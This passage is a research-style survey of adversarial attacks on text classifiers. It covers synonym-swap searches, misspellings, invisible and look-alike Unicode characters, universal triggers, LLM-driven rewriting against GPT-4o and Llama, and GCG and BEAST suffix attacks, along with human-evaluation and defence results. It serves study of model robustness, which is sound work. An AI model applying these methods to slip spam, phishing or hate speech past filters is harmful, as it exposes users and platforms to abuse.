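PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) also uses a greedy search, but it takes synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, instead of from embeddings. It ranks words by combining each word's importance with how much a substitution changes the predicted probability. An important word with no effective synonym therefore doesn't automatically come first.

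BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words by hiding them instead of deleting them. Its main change is that it uses BERT in its original form, a model trained to fill in missing words, to suggest replacements that fit the surrounding sentence. TextFooler takes its replacements from an embedding, which gives "show" the same neighbours in every sentence, so it once replaced "show" with "testify" in a sentence about showing someone ransom money.

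In BERT-Attack, Li and colleagues leave the original word visible when they ask BERT for replacements. If they hid "cat" in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. BERT still often suggests antonyms, so they use a dictionary to filter these out for sentiment tasks. Rare words are harder to replace because BERT splits them into pieces. With 50 suggestions per piece, a word split into three pieces has 125,000 possible replacements, which BERT-Attack ranks by perplexity.

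The genetic attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* replaces the greedy search with one that keeps 60 altered versions of the text at once. Each round has three steps:

- **Selection:** Versions that the model gives a higher probability of the wrong label are more likely to become parents of the next round.
- **Crossover:** A new version takes each word at random from one of its two parents. "Horrific acting, terrible plot" and "terrible acting, horrifying plot" could produce "horrific acting, horrifying plot".
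- **Mutation:** The attack replaces one more word in the new version, choosing the neighbour that most raises the probability of the wrong label among those that fit the context.

The search stops when a version succeeds or after 20 rounds. It can find combinations of words that a greedy search would miss. Against a recurrent network that classifies film reviews, it succeeded 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy search using the same kind of replacement succeeded 52% of the time and changed 19%. However, every version in every round needs queries.

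Sememe-based swarm search chooses replacements by their sememes, which are basic units of meaning. A dictionary called HowNet lists the sememes of each word, and words with the same sememes can replace each other. The attack then uses particle swarm optimisation, which keeps many versions of the text and moves each one towards its own best version so far and the best version in the whole group. The attack is very effective but, as later measurements show, needs an extremely large number of queries.

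### Searching with only the label

If the model returns only a label, deleting a word usually has no visible effect. The probability of "positive" may fall from 0.94 to 0.58, but the model returns "positive" both times. An attacker therefore can't rank words by deleting them or tell whether a replacement has helped.

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, first make a text that the victim model misclassifies, however clumsy it is, and then revise it to be closer to the original. The attacker needs only the model's predicted label to check that each new version is still misclassified. They can measure how close it is to the original without querying the model, by computing sentence similarity on their own computer.

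The attack first replaces randomly chosen words, up to 30% of the text, with random synonyms until the label flips. It then puts original words back, starting with those that most increase similarity to the original text, as long as the label stays wrong. Finally, a genetic algorithm searches for better synonyms for the words that still differ. It chooses parents by their similarity to the original text, whereas Alzantot and colleagues used the probability of the wrong label.

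Suppose replacing six words in a 20-word review flips its label. The attacker restores each original word separately, using six queries, and finds that the label stays wrong for four of them. Restoring all four together may still correct the label, because the label can stay wrong when either of two replacements is removed but not when both are. The attacker therefore restores the words one at a time and checks the label after each. If three words can be restored, the genetic algorithm has three replacements left to improve.

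These stages greatly reduce the number of changed words. On IMDB, the random start alone changed 20.1% of the words, while the full attack changed 3.1%. The attack lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.0% to 1.1%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler, which has access to the model's probabilities. A longer search may partly explain the lower accuracy. Maheshwary and colleagues don't report how many queries the attack used, but their settings allow 100 rounds with 29 recombined texts in each. Testing those texts could take up to 2,900 queries, in addition to those used to test synonyms in each mutation.

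They describe the label-only setting as new for language, although Lowd and Meek's search for good words had already relied on labels alone.

In GBDA, the attacker optimises token probabilities on a surrogate model, draws many texts from them, and sends these to the victim model until the label changes. Guo and colleagues used GPT-2 as the surrogate and allowed up to 1,000 draws per text. Having many draws partly explains why GBDA transferred much better than TextFooler, which had only one altered text to try on each new model. The attacker needs labelled data to train the surrogate for the same task as the victim model.

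### How many queries does an attack need?

Each query may cost money, and a long series of nearly identical texts from one account can alert the model's owner. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each attack and the average number of queries per text. The first three rows come from Li and colleagues, and the last from Guo and colleagues. Before the attacks, accuracy was between 90.9% and 97.3%. Yelp is a collection of business reviews.

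| Attack | What it sees | IMDB: accuracy | IMDB: queries | Yelp: accuracy | Yelp: queries | AG News: accuracy | AG News: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | Probabilities | 45.7% | 6,493 | 31.0% | 6,137 | 51% | 3,495 |
| TextFooler | Probabilities | 13.6% | 1,134 | 6.6% | 743 | 12.5% | 357 |
| BERT-Attack | Probabilities | 11.4% | 454 | 5.1% | 273 | 10.6% | 213 |
| GBDA from GPT-2 | Labels | 8.5% | 116 | 2.6% | 43 | 8.8% | 107 |

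The genetic attack's IMDB figures come from only 50 reviews, and the attack did much worse against BERT than against the older network it was originally tested on. GBDA's query counts exclude its optimisation on the surrogate model, a step the victim model's owner never sees.

TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack search for replacements from scratch for each new text. Classifiers tend to rely on the same words across texts, so an attacker could learn in advance which replacements work. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, build a dictionary of such replacements for sentiment classifiers. Like Lowd and Meek's good words, the replacements work on many texts.

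To build the dictionary, they take the 200 most frequent suitable words in the IMDB reviews. For each word, they use a modified TextFooler to attack 100 reviews that contain it, then record and score the replacements that flip the label. A replacement scores higher if it greatly lowers the classifier's confidence, if it has often worked before, and if it also ranks as important in a simple model fitted to the classifier's outputs. It scores lower if it changes the meaning of the sentence.

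The attack uses two dictionaries, one for making positive reviews look negative and one for the reverse. Reversing a good replacement rarely gives another good one. Changing "brilliant" to "brainy" can make a positive review look negative, but changing "brainy" to "brilliant" does little to make a negative review look positive, partly because "brainy" is rare. When Enhos and colleagues reversed one dictionary, it overlapped with the other by only about 5%.

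During an attack, the first query determines which dictionary to use. The attacker then applies the highest-scoring replacements until the label flips or 30 replacements have failed. After that, it restores any words that didn't need to change. The attacker also updates the scores as it learns which replacements work. The table shows results against BERT on IMDB reviews.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Words changed | Average queries |
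|---|---|---|---|
| Sememe-based swarm search | 100.00% | 8.13% | 104,624 |
| PWWS | 97.39% | 7.35% | 1,439 |
| BERT-Attack | 99.58% | 4.23% | 787 |
| TextFooler | 99.01% | 14.06% | 107 |
| E2A | 99.36% | 4.07% | 39.26 |
| Dictionary, no earlier attacks | 98.51% | 5.43% | 29.11 |
| Dictionary, after 2,000 attacks | 99.70% | 5.35% | 27.49 |
| Dictionary from another model, after 2,000 attacks | 99.29% | 4.98% | 30.01 |

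E2A, the closest competitor, learns in advance which words matter but doesn't rank their replacements. The dictionary attack needs about 30% fewer queries than E2A, or roughly 12 fewer per review.

These averages don't include the queries needed to build the dictionary. For each of 200 words, Enhos and colleagues aim for 100 successful attacks on each of 100 reviews, or two million in total. If the attacker ran these on the victim model, the owner would have far more chances to notice than with TextFooler. The attack in the last row is more realistic because the attacker builds the dictionary on a similar model of their own, and it needs only two or three more queries per review. A dictionary built on BERT worked against a convolutional network too, with a 96.77% success rate and an average of 35.26 queries before any adaptation.

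The query counts for older attacks depend heavily on the setup. Li and colleagues found that TextFooler needed more than twice as many queries as BERT-Attack on IMDB, while Enhos and colleagues found that it needed about a seventh as many as BERT-Attack. TextFooler's ranking alone takes one query per word, and the IMDB reviews in Jin and colleagues' test averaged 215 words. Enhos and colleagues' average of 107 queries for TextFooler suggests that they used shorter texts or ran the attack differently. Their comparison with E2A comes from a single setup, so the reduction in queries could also differ in other setups.

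The dictionary was tested only on English film reviews with two possible labels. To attack a classifier that sorts news into four topics, an attacker would need new dictionaries, probably at least one for each original topic.

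## What can be done with characters, added phrases and full rewrites?

Besides substituting synonyms, an attacker can mislead a classifier by changing a few characters inside a word, adding a phrase to an otherwise unchanged text, or rewriting the whole text.

### Misspelled words

Classifiers that work with whole words have a fixed dictionary, often of no more than 50,000 entries. They give every string outside it the same embedding, labelled "unknown". *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepWordBug, an attack that exploits this weakness. There are about eight billion possible seven-letter strings, so a typo in a seven-letter word almost always produces a string outside the dictionary. A person who reads "in my herat" understands "heart", but the model receives the same vector it would for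 random letters.

Newer models such as BERT break an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces instead of marking it as unknown. This only partly solves the problem, because the pieces may reflect little of the word's meaning. "Foolish" may be a single token that the model associates with negative reviews, while "fo0lish" might become "fo", "0" and "lish".

DeepWordBug ranks the words by importance. One of its scores, suited to recurrent networks, rates "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant" by querying the model with "favorite restaurant" and with "restaurant" and taking the difference between the two probabilities. It then makes one random edit to each of the most important words, by swapping two neighbouring letters or by replacing, deleting or inserting one. The attack doesn't check whether each edit helped, so the number of queries grows only in proportion to the length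 of the text.

On emails from the Enron collection, which average 190 words, an attack limited to 30 edits cut a recurrent network's accuracy at detecting spam from 96.4% to 25.8%. Misspelling randomly chosen words cut it to 67.8%. A network that reads single characters and has no dictionary of words kept over 75% accuracy on the same emails under attack. But on six of the other seven datasets, the attack reduced that network's accuracy by more than half.

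The same limit of 30 edits is far too high for short texts. News items in the AG News collection average 41 words, so the attack could misspell about three words in four. It cut the recurrent network's accuracy from 90.5% to 21.3%, but no reader would take the altered items for normal news.

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) uses fewer edits by testing each one before keeping it. For every important word, it tries up to five changes: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a character with a similar-looking one (such as "o" with zero), and replacing the whole word with a close neighbour. It keeps the change that most lowers the probability of the correct label. To save queries, it starts with the sentences that most strongly support that label.

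TextBugger fooled Amazon's and Microsoft's online sentiment services on every film review they had classified correctly, changing 1.2% of the words for Amazon and 5.7% for Microsoft. It succeeded 60.1% of the time against Google's Perspective, which rates comments for toxicity. When Li and colleagues ran a spelling checker on the text first, success against Amazon fell from 100% to 20.8%, but success against Perspective fell only to 35.6%. The checker corrected fewer than 10% of the whole-word replacements, which contain no spelling mistakes.

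The misspellings hardly affected human readers, who gave 94.9% of the altered texts their original label, compared with 95.5% of unaltered texts. They noticed only 30% of the added errors. About a third of all errors in the sample were already in the original reviews and comments. The same typos would probably stand out more in a message supposedly from a bank.

### Characters a reader can't see

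Unicode, the standard that computers use to store text, gives every character its own number. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" usually look identical on screen but have different numbers, so a model treats them as different characters. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) studied these look-alikes and three other ways to make the stored text differ from the displayed text. Invisible characters have no width, so they don't appear on screen, but the model still receives them. Control characters for including Hebrew or Arabic in English text can make letters display in a different order from their stored order. Deletion characters can hide a neighbouring character from the reader while leaving it in the stored text.

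In one example from Boucher and colleagues, hidden changes to an insult lowered a classifier's toxicity score from 96.8% to 8.2%. In another, a person sees an instruction to send money to account 1234, but the stored digits are 4321, and a translation program outputs 4321. A genetic algorithm chose where to put the changes without using the models' gradients. One change significantly reduced a vulnerable model's performance, and three made most models useless. Commercial systems from Microsoft and Google were also vulnerable.

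The attack mainly disrupts the step that cuts text into tokens. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on systems that check claims against evidence, explains that the altered characters are missing from the model's vocabulary, so the model receives an "unknown" token or the wrong word pieces. The study found that this often hid names and main verbs from the model.

Hidden characters are the closest that text comes to an invisible pixel change. The displayed wording stays the same, so nobody has to judge whether the meaning is preserved, as they would with a synonym. But the model's input can change much more than in a pixel attack, which shifts the input numbers only slightly, because a hidden character can replace one token with several unrelated ones.

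Hidden characters are also much easier to remove than pixel changes. Every pixel value in an altered photograph could occur in an ordinary photograph, so no simple rule can identify the perturbation. English text rarely contains an invisible character or a Cyrillic letter in the middle of a Latin-script word, so software can delete hidden characters and replace look-alikes with ordinary letters before the model receives the text. It can also turn the text into an image and use character recognition to recover what a person would see.

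Some languages and emoji use invisible joining characters, so a service that normalises text by deleting them all would damage legitimate messages. Standard Unicode normalisation keeps Cyrillic and Latin letters separate, so the software needs an additional table of look-alike letters.

Spammers were using hidden characters before researchers studied them as attacks on neural networks. In 2018, developers of the spam filter SpamAssassin discussed how to handle invisible characters in sextortion scams, in which the sender threatens to release intimate material unless the victim pays. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes phishing messages, found by the security team Avanan in late 2018, that had invisible characters inside malicious web addresses and evaded Microsoft's protections for Office 365. These cases show that criminals used the technique, but not how common it was. They also don't show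 that it fooled a machine-learning model, since hidden characters can defeat a simple list of blocked addresses too.

Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, tested look-alike letters, invisible characters and typos on hateful tweets, and their best attack evaded detection for 86.8% of them. The tests seem to date from about 2019. Perspective returned no score for some heavily altered tweets because it could no longer identify their language. A platform could hold such posts for review, so using too many look-alikes can draw attention to a message. By then, Perspective also gave high toxicity scores to misspelled insults that had evaded it in an earlier study.

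*AdvChar* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues, 2025) replaced an average of two characters per text with look-alikes and reached success rates of up to 80% against models including BERT and GPT-2. The attack finds important words with a tool that highlights which words influenced the classifier. It also tries to keep those highlights the same, so that someone checking them won't notice anything unusual.

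### One phrase for every text

The attacks on words and characters usually start again for each new text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, instead look for one short phrase, called a universal trigger, that produces a chosen label when the attacker adds it to almost any text. The attacker solves

$$\min_{t_{\text{adv}}}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[L\big(\tilde{y},\ f(t_{\text{adv}};\,t)\big)\Big]$$

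where $t_{\text{adv}}$ is the trigger, $t$ is a text from the collection $\mathcal{T}$, $\tilde{y}$ is the label the attacker wants, and $f(t_{\text{adv}};t)$ is the model's output when the trigger comes before the text. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the texts.

The search starts with a meaningless trigger such as "the the the" and improves it with HotFlip's estimate, using the average gradient over a batch of texts. The attacker picks the token with the lowest estimate instead of the highest, because the loss now measures the distance from the label they want. They then repeat this with new batches. Averaging favours words that work on many texts, so a word that lowers the loss by 0.1 on each of ten reviews ranks above one that lowers it by 2 on one review but raises it by 0.3 on the other nine.

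Wallace and colleagues excluded obvious sentiment words because putting "amazing" in front of a negative review would be a trivial attack. Their search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut a recurrent network's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. "Comedy comedy blutarsky" cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers worked better. Accuracy on positive reviews fell to 46% with one word and to 13% with ten.

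Adding a single word was enough to fool models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the second sentence did follow, putting "nobody" in front of it cut the accuracy of three models from about 90% to 0.5% or less. One of these models was not used to find the trigger, so the trigger also transferred. The models had learned a shortcut from their training data, where certain words are strong clues to the label. But some of these errors may not be real, because "nobody" also affects the meaning. It is debatable whether "Nobody two men are sitting down" still follows from a description of two seated men.

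Triggers resemble Lowd and Meek's good words. The main difference is that the gradient search optimises a trigger's words together. Once the attacker has a trigger, they and anyone they share it with can use it without sending more queries. A defender who discovers the phrase can block it just as easily.

Most early triggers are also easy to notice because they make no sense. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that simple checks can catch phrases such as "zoning tapping fiennes", and aims for natural-sounding triggers instead. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already produced triggers that looked natural to people and still worked.

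### Rewriting the whole text

A paraphrase can change the order of a sentence as well as its words. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, trained a neural network to rewrite a sentence in a requested grammatical form. For example, "The acting was superb, though the plot dragged" could become "Though the plot dragged, the acting was superb". An attacker can request several forms and keep any version the classifier gets wrong. Vijayaraghavan et al. (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, combined paraphrasing with character changes in one model.

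Large language models remove the need to train a special paraphrasing network, and they can revise their attempts based on the victim model's answers. *From Insight to Exploit*, by Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, describes two such attacks, which only need the victim model's label. The more elaborate one, Dynamic Deceptor, gives language models four separate jobs:

1. One model explains why the victim model probably chose its label.
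2. A second turns that explanation into instructions for changing the text.
3. A third rewrites the text according to those instructions.
4. A fourth scores how similar the new text is to the original.

If the new text still gets the correct label or differs too much from the original, the models receive this feedback and try again, for up to eight rounds. The attack queries the victim model about ten times at most, although the attacker also has to run the other models. The simpler attack, Static Deceptor, uses one model with fixed instructions to do the first three jobs.

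The table gives attack success rates against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, two general-purpose language models from 2024 that Sultana and colleagues prompted to act as classifiers. In the first four columns of results, the attacker uses the same language model that it attacks. In the last column, GPT-4o runs Dynamic Deceptor against Llama.

| Task | GPT-4o: Dynamic | GPT-4o: Static | Llama: Dynamic | Llama: Static | GPT-4o against Llama |
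|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% | 53.1% |
| Second spam collection | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% | 93.1% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% | 53.0% |

An older attack, in which a language model makes typos, swaps synonyms or paraphrases without feedback, succeeded at most about 1% of the time, so feedback and targeted instructions seem to matter a lot. Dynamic Deceptor cost about 7 cents per text with GPT-4o, and Static Deceptor cost 1.5 cents. A spammer could pay that once and send the same message to many people, although a filter might then learn to recognise it.

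The success rates probably overstate how well the attacks preserve the original content. Sultana and colleagues read the rewritten hate speech and found that it was often less aggressive. If a rewrite removes the hateful content, a classifier that no longer flags it may be right. This could help explain why every successful hate-speech rewrite also fooled a separate classifier. In spam messages, the rewriting model often replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders. A spammer would have to put them back, which might make the filter block the message again. Static Deceptor's high scores on spam with Llama have a similar weakness, because many of its texts kept only fragments of the original message.

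*Advancing text adversarial example generation using large language models* (Madrueño, Fernández-Isabel and colleagues, 2025) combines changes at several levels. A language model first paraphrases the text. The attack then finds the words that most affect the victim model's score and has the language model replace them with synonyms, misspell them or insert neutral words next to them. On two sentiment tasks, it deceived the victim models 29% to 85% more than the best earlier methods tested and preserved the meaning about as well. If these are relative gains, a success rate of 40% would rise to between 52% and 74%.

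### Which changes are easiest to catch?

Fluent rewrites are the hardest of these attacks to filter. Sultana and colleagues tested filters that flag text with unusually high perplexity, set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary texts. These filters missed at least 91% of Dynamic Deceptor's successful rewrites. A language model asked to detect the manipulation missed at least 95% of these rewrites and wrongly flagged 6% to 31% of unaltered texts.

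| Attack | Queries to the victim model | What a reader sees | How easily software can filter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | Roughly in proportion to text length, plus any tests of edits | Typos, which may look ordinary in reviews and comments | A spelling checker stops many, but misses most whole-word replacements |
| Hidden or look-alike characters | Repeated queries if the attacker searches for the best positions | Usually nothing | Normalisation removes most, with care for other languages |
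| Universal trigger | None for each new text, if the attacker finds the trigger on a surrogate model | Often a nonsensical phrase | Easy if the phrase is known or nonsensical, harder if it sounds natural |
| Rewriting with a language model | About ten at most for Dynamic Deceptor | Fluent text, sometimes with milder or missing content | Difficult, because the text looks ordinary |

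## Do text attacks survive human readers and newer language models?

Researchers report success rates above 80% for many word-replacement attacks. These rates include every altered text that fools the victim model and passes the attack's automatic checks, even if a person would understand it differently from the original. Most of these rates also come from tests on BERT and models of similar size. The version of BERT that Morris and colleagues attacked has 110 million parameters, while some classifiers in later tests have more than ten billion.

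### Asking people whether the meaning survived

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, which introduced the genetic attack, included a study in which people classified the altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues think asking people about similarity is misleading, because two sentences that share nearly all their words look similar even when they mean different things.

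Morris and colleagues retested the genetic attack and TextFooler with a more precise question. They showed people the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked them to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) whether the changes preserved the original meaning. They collected ten ratings for each text and required an average of at least 4.

TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT then classified the review as negative instead of positive, and many people would probably do so too.

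The attacks also made the grammar worse. LanguageTool, a grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "A grates, lanky flick" for "A grating, emaciated flick". When people saw a mixture of original sentences and sentences altered by TextFooler, they could tell which was which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

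Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its limits until people agreed that the replacements preserved the meaning. Based on people's ratings of word pairs, they required a similarity of at least 0.9 between a word and its replacement in the counter-fitted embeddings. They also used people's ratings to set the minimum similarity between whole texts at 0.98. The new version rejects any replacement that adds an error LanguageTool can detect. The table shows how these changes affected the attack on BERT. SNLI and MNLI are collections of sentence pairs in which the model has to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first.

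| Dataset | Success with original limits | Success with strict limits | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | Not rated | Not rated |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | Not rated | Not rated |

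Most of the fall in attack success comes from the limit on word similarity. Without it, success rose back to between 53% and 87%, depending on the dataset. Removing only the limit on whole texts gave 23% to 45%, and removing only the grammar check added less than two percentage points. The low success rates therefore depend heavily on setting the word limit at 0.9. People helped set that value by judging pairs of words out of context, so it will reject some replacements that would have been fine in a particular sentence.

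The model clearly misclassified some of the texts that passed. One reviewer advised people to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" made BERT label the review positive.

The same tests corrected an earlier comparison in which TextFooler had appeared stronger than the genetic attack but had looser limits. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches TextFooler's limits, the genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's greedy search 91.1%. With the strict limits, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%. However, the genetic search needed about 40 times as many queries under TextFooler's limits.

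### Nine attacks, 378 readers

A larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), asked readers simpler questions. It used nine word-replacement attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and showed 378 people the altered texts that the model misclassified. Each person read five altered and five original reviews in random order, labelled each one positive or negative, and said whether they thought a computer had altered it.

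Readers gave the intended label to 71.86% of the altered texts. They disagreed with the label on the other 28%, but also on 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points of the disagreement. Readers suspected alteration in 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. The table gives the results for seven of the attacks. BAE and CLARE choose replacements in much the same way as BERT-Attack.

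| Texts from | Readers gave the intended label | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Faster version of the genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| Sememe-based swarm search | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| Original reviews | 88.78% | 21.43% |

Readers found texts from BAE and CLARE less suspicious than those from most of the other attacks, but labelled them only slightly more accurately than chance. An attack that aims for fluent text can therefore produce many "successes" in which the classifier is right.

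Of everything Dyrmishi and colleagues measured, clarity was most closely related to readers' suspicions. Readers suspected 87% of the altered texts they found least clear and 26% of those they found clearest. They also reported that the attack had added grammatical errors to 40.6% of the texts, while the grammar checker LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%. The strict version of TextFooler relies on LanguageTool, so its texts may contain more errors than the tool detects.

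The suspicion figures are probably too high for everyday reading. The questionnaire told people that some texts might be computer-altered, so they were looking for changes. Texts with more changes also looked more suspicious, and Dyrmishi and colleagues spread the number of changes evenly, up to 40% of the words for most attacks, while a real attack may change far fewer. The number of changes had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the right label, so the labelling result is less affected. All the texts were English reviews of at most 50 words.

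The two studies found very similar levels of suspicion among readers. In the test by Morris and colleagues, people flagged 57% of TextFooler's sentences and 19% of the originals. The studies' results on meaning can both be right, because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be obviously negative. In one study, TextFooler's texts fell well short of the required rating for preserving meaning, while in the other, readers labelled them almost as accurately as the originals. For example, changing "clever bits" to "clever smithereens" makes a sentence odd but doesn't change the reviewer's opinion of the film.

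TextFooler's success rate therefore depends on what the attacker needs. The table combines the two studies for 100 film-review sentences that BERT originally classified correctly. The middle two rows are rough estimates because they apply the shares that Dyrmishi and colleagues found to a success rate that Morris and colleagues measured on a different model.

| What counts as success | Sentences out of 100 |
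|---|---|
| BERT gives the wrong label | 87 |
| BERT gives the wrong label, and readers give the original one | About 74 |
| BERT gives the wrong label, and readers don't suspect a computer | About 33 |
| BERT gives the wrong label, and the text passes the strict limits | 11 |

### What people rejected when building AdvGLUE

Fewer altered texts survive when the task depends on exact meaning. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a test set called AdvGLUE from existing collections of film-review sentences, sentence pairs and questions. They altered these texts with automatic attacks, then used software to keep only those that fooled all three of the models used to make them. The software also removed texts in which a word-level attack had changed more than 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each remaining text, and the researchers kept it only if at least four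 chose the original label.

About 90% of the generated texts failed somewhere in this process. Software removed 60% to 80% of the texts before anyone read them. Of those that people read, 30% to 40% failed because the readers disagreed with each other, and another 20% to 30% because they agreed on a different label, so human checking rejected 50% to 70% of the texts it covered. Wang and colleagues summarise the overall result as 90% of the texts either changing the meaning or misleading people, but their breakdown doesn't support that.

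Even that figure may be high for the attacks in general. If an alteration changes the correct label, every good model should change its answer, and the text will appear to have fooled all of them. The software kept only texts that fooled three models, so those texts probably included an unusually large share whose meaning had changed.

After all the filtering, no attack succeeded more than 11% of the time on any task. TextFooler's success rate fell from 95.4% to 9.0% on film-review sentences, and from 61.5% to 1.6% on MNLI. TextBugger, which Wang and colleagues used to make misspellings, did better on MNLI, where its rate fell from 69.4% to 8.9%.

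The texts that survived were hard for every model tested. The average score of ELECTRA, a successor to BERT, dropped from 93.2 on the ordinary tasks to 41.7 on AdvGLUE, which also includes some examples written by people. The best model, DeBERTa, scored 60.9. These scores don't measure how often an attack succeeds, because Wang and colleagues chose automatically generated texts that had already fooled similar models.

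### Does a change have to go unnoticed?

Studies like these assume that an altered text should look like something a person might have written. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) likewise argues that a practical attack has to be unnoticeable, grammatical and faithful to the original meaning. It accepts invalid words and broken grammar only when the aim is to make a model more robust.

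Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) disagree in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, arguing that security research should start from what real attackers want and test attacks on security tasks. A spammer who writes "Ch3ap l0ans, no cred1t check, call t0day" has not tried to hide the changes, but the message still works if it gets past the filter and someone calls.

To support this kind of research, Chen and colleagues released Advbench, a collection of datasets, and a simple rule-based attack. *Q-FAKER* (2025), which presents an attack that doesn't query the victim model, uses Advbench to test the detection of spam, leaked company or personal information, disinformation, and toxic comments.

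Dyrmishi and colleagues reply that spam, phishing and fake news eventually have to persuade people. They describe a fake news item that got past a detector after an attack inserted made-up names such as "Donald Hobo", but few readers would believe it.

Both sides agree that an attack must preserve the harmful content. A rewritten insult that no longer offends anyone is useless to the sender, however natural it sounds. The two sides disagree only about whether it matters if readers notice the change, and the answer varies from case to case.

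An advertisement for pills or an abusive comment can still work when its text is visibly mangled. An email that claims to come from a bank, or a news report that readers are supposed to believe, has to look genuine, so the share of such texts that readers suspect matters as much as the share that fool the model. Testing whether a classifier understands language requires a different standard, much closer to the strict limits of Morris and colleagues. The altered sentence must keep the same correct label, but it doesn't have to fool a suspicious reader.

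Sometimes nobody reads the text, such as when a company uses software to turn thousands of customer comments into a satisfaction score. An attacker who wants to distort the score doesn't have to convince a human reader, so human ratings of the text are a poor measure of the risk.

### Are larger models harder to fool?

The term "large language model" can be misleading in this literature. In *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models*, Vitorino, Maia and Praça (2024) tested BERT and four models of its generation, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, ALBERT and XLNet. They attacked these models on sentences from film reviews, using BERT-Attack, typos, and a checklist attack, which replaces words only with entries from a prepared list.

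| Attack | Texts misclassified | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 80–100% | 2.4–3.1 | 85–135 |
| Typos | 50–90% | 1.6–1.8 | 339–381 |
| Checklist | 10–40% | 1.1–1.2 | About 2 |

The ranges cover the five models. BERT-Attack succeeded least often (80%) against RoBERTa, which has more capacity and training data than BERT. But this is weak evidence that better training helps, because Vitorino and colleagues don't say how many texts they attacked. Every rate they report is a multiple of ten, so the sample may have been very small.

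Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested the effect of model size much more directly. They trained classifiers from two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). Models in the same family have similar designs, so size is the main difference between them.

The tasks included detecting spam emails, judging film reviews, and choosing the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. Two artificial tasks were to check whether two passwords matched and to decide which of two words was longer.

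All three attacks leave the original text alone and add a short string of tokens to the end:

- **Random tokens:** The attacker adds ten random tokens and keeps drawing new sets until one works or the allowed number of queries runs out.
- **Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG):** This white-box attack also adds ten tokens. The search resembles the one for universal triggers, but it starts again for every text.
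- **BEAST:** This black-box attack builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time. It keeps the seven best strings so far and tries seven continuations of each, so it tests 49 candidates per step, or roughly 1,200 per text.

Adding a string to the end of a text mostly avoids the question of whether its meaning has changed. The correct label can't change in the two artificial tasks, and Howe and colleagues checked a sample of texts by hand for the other tasks. A reader would often notice the extra tokens, though that may not matter to a spammer. Software may have more trouble noticing them, since BEAST's strings got past a perplexity filter on a random sample.

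Larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, increasing the model's size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters raised the attack's success rate. Size made no difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models resisted somewhat better on film reviews and on the task about harmful answers, but not on spam. A company therefore can't assume that a larger model will make its spam filter harder to fool.

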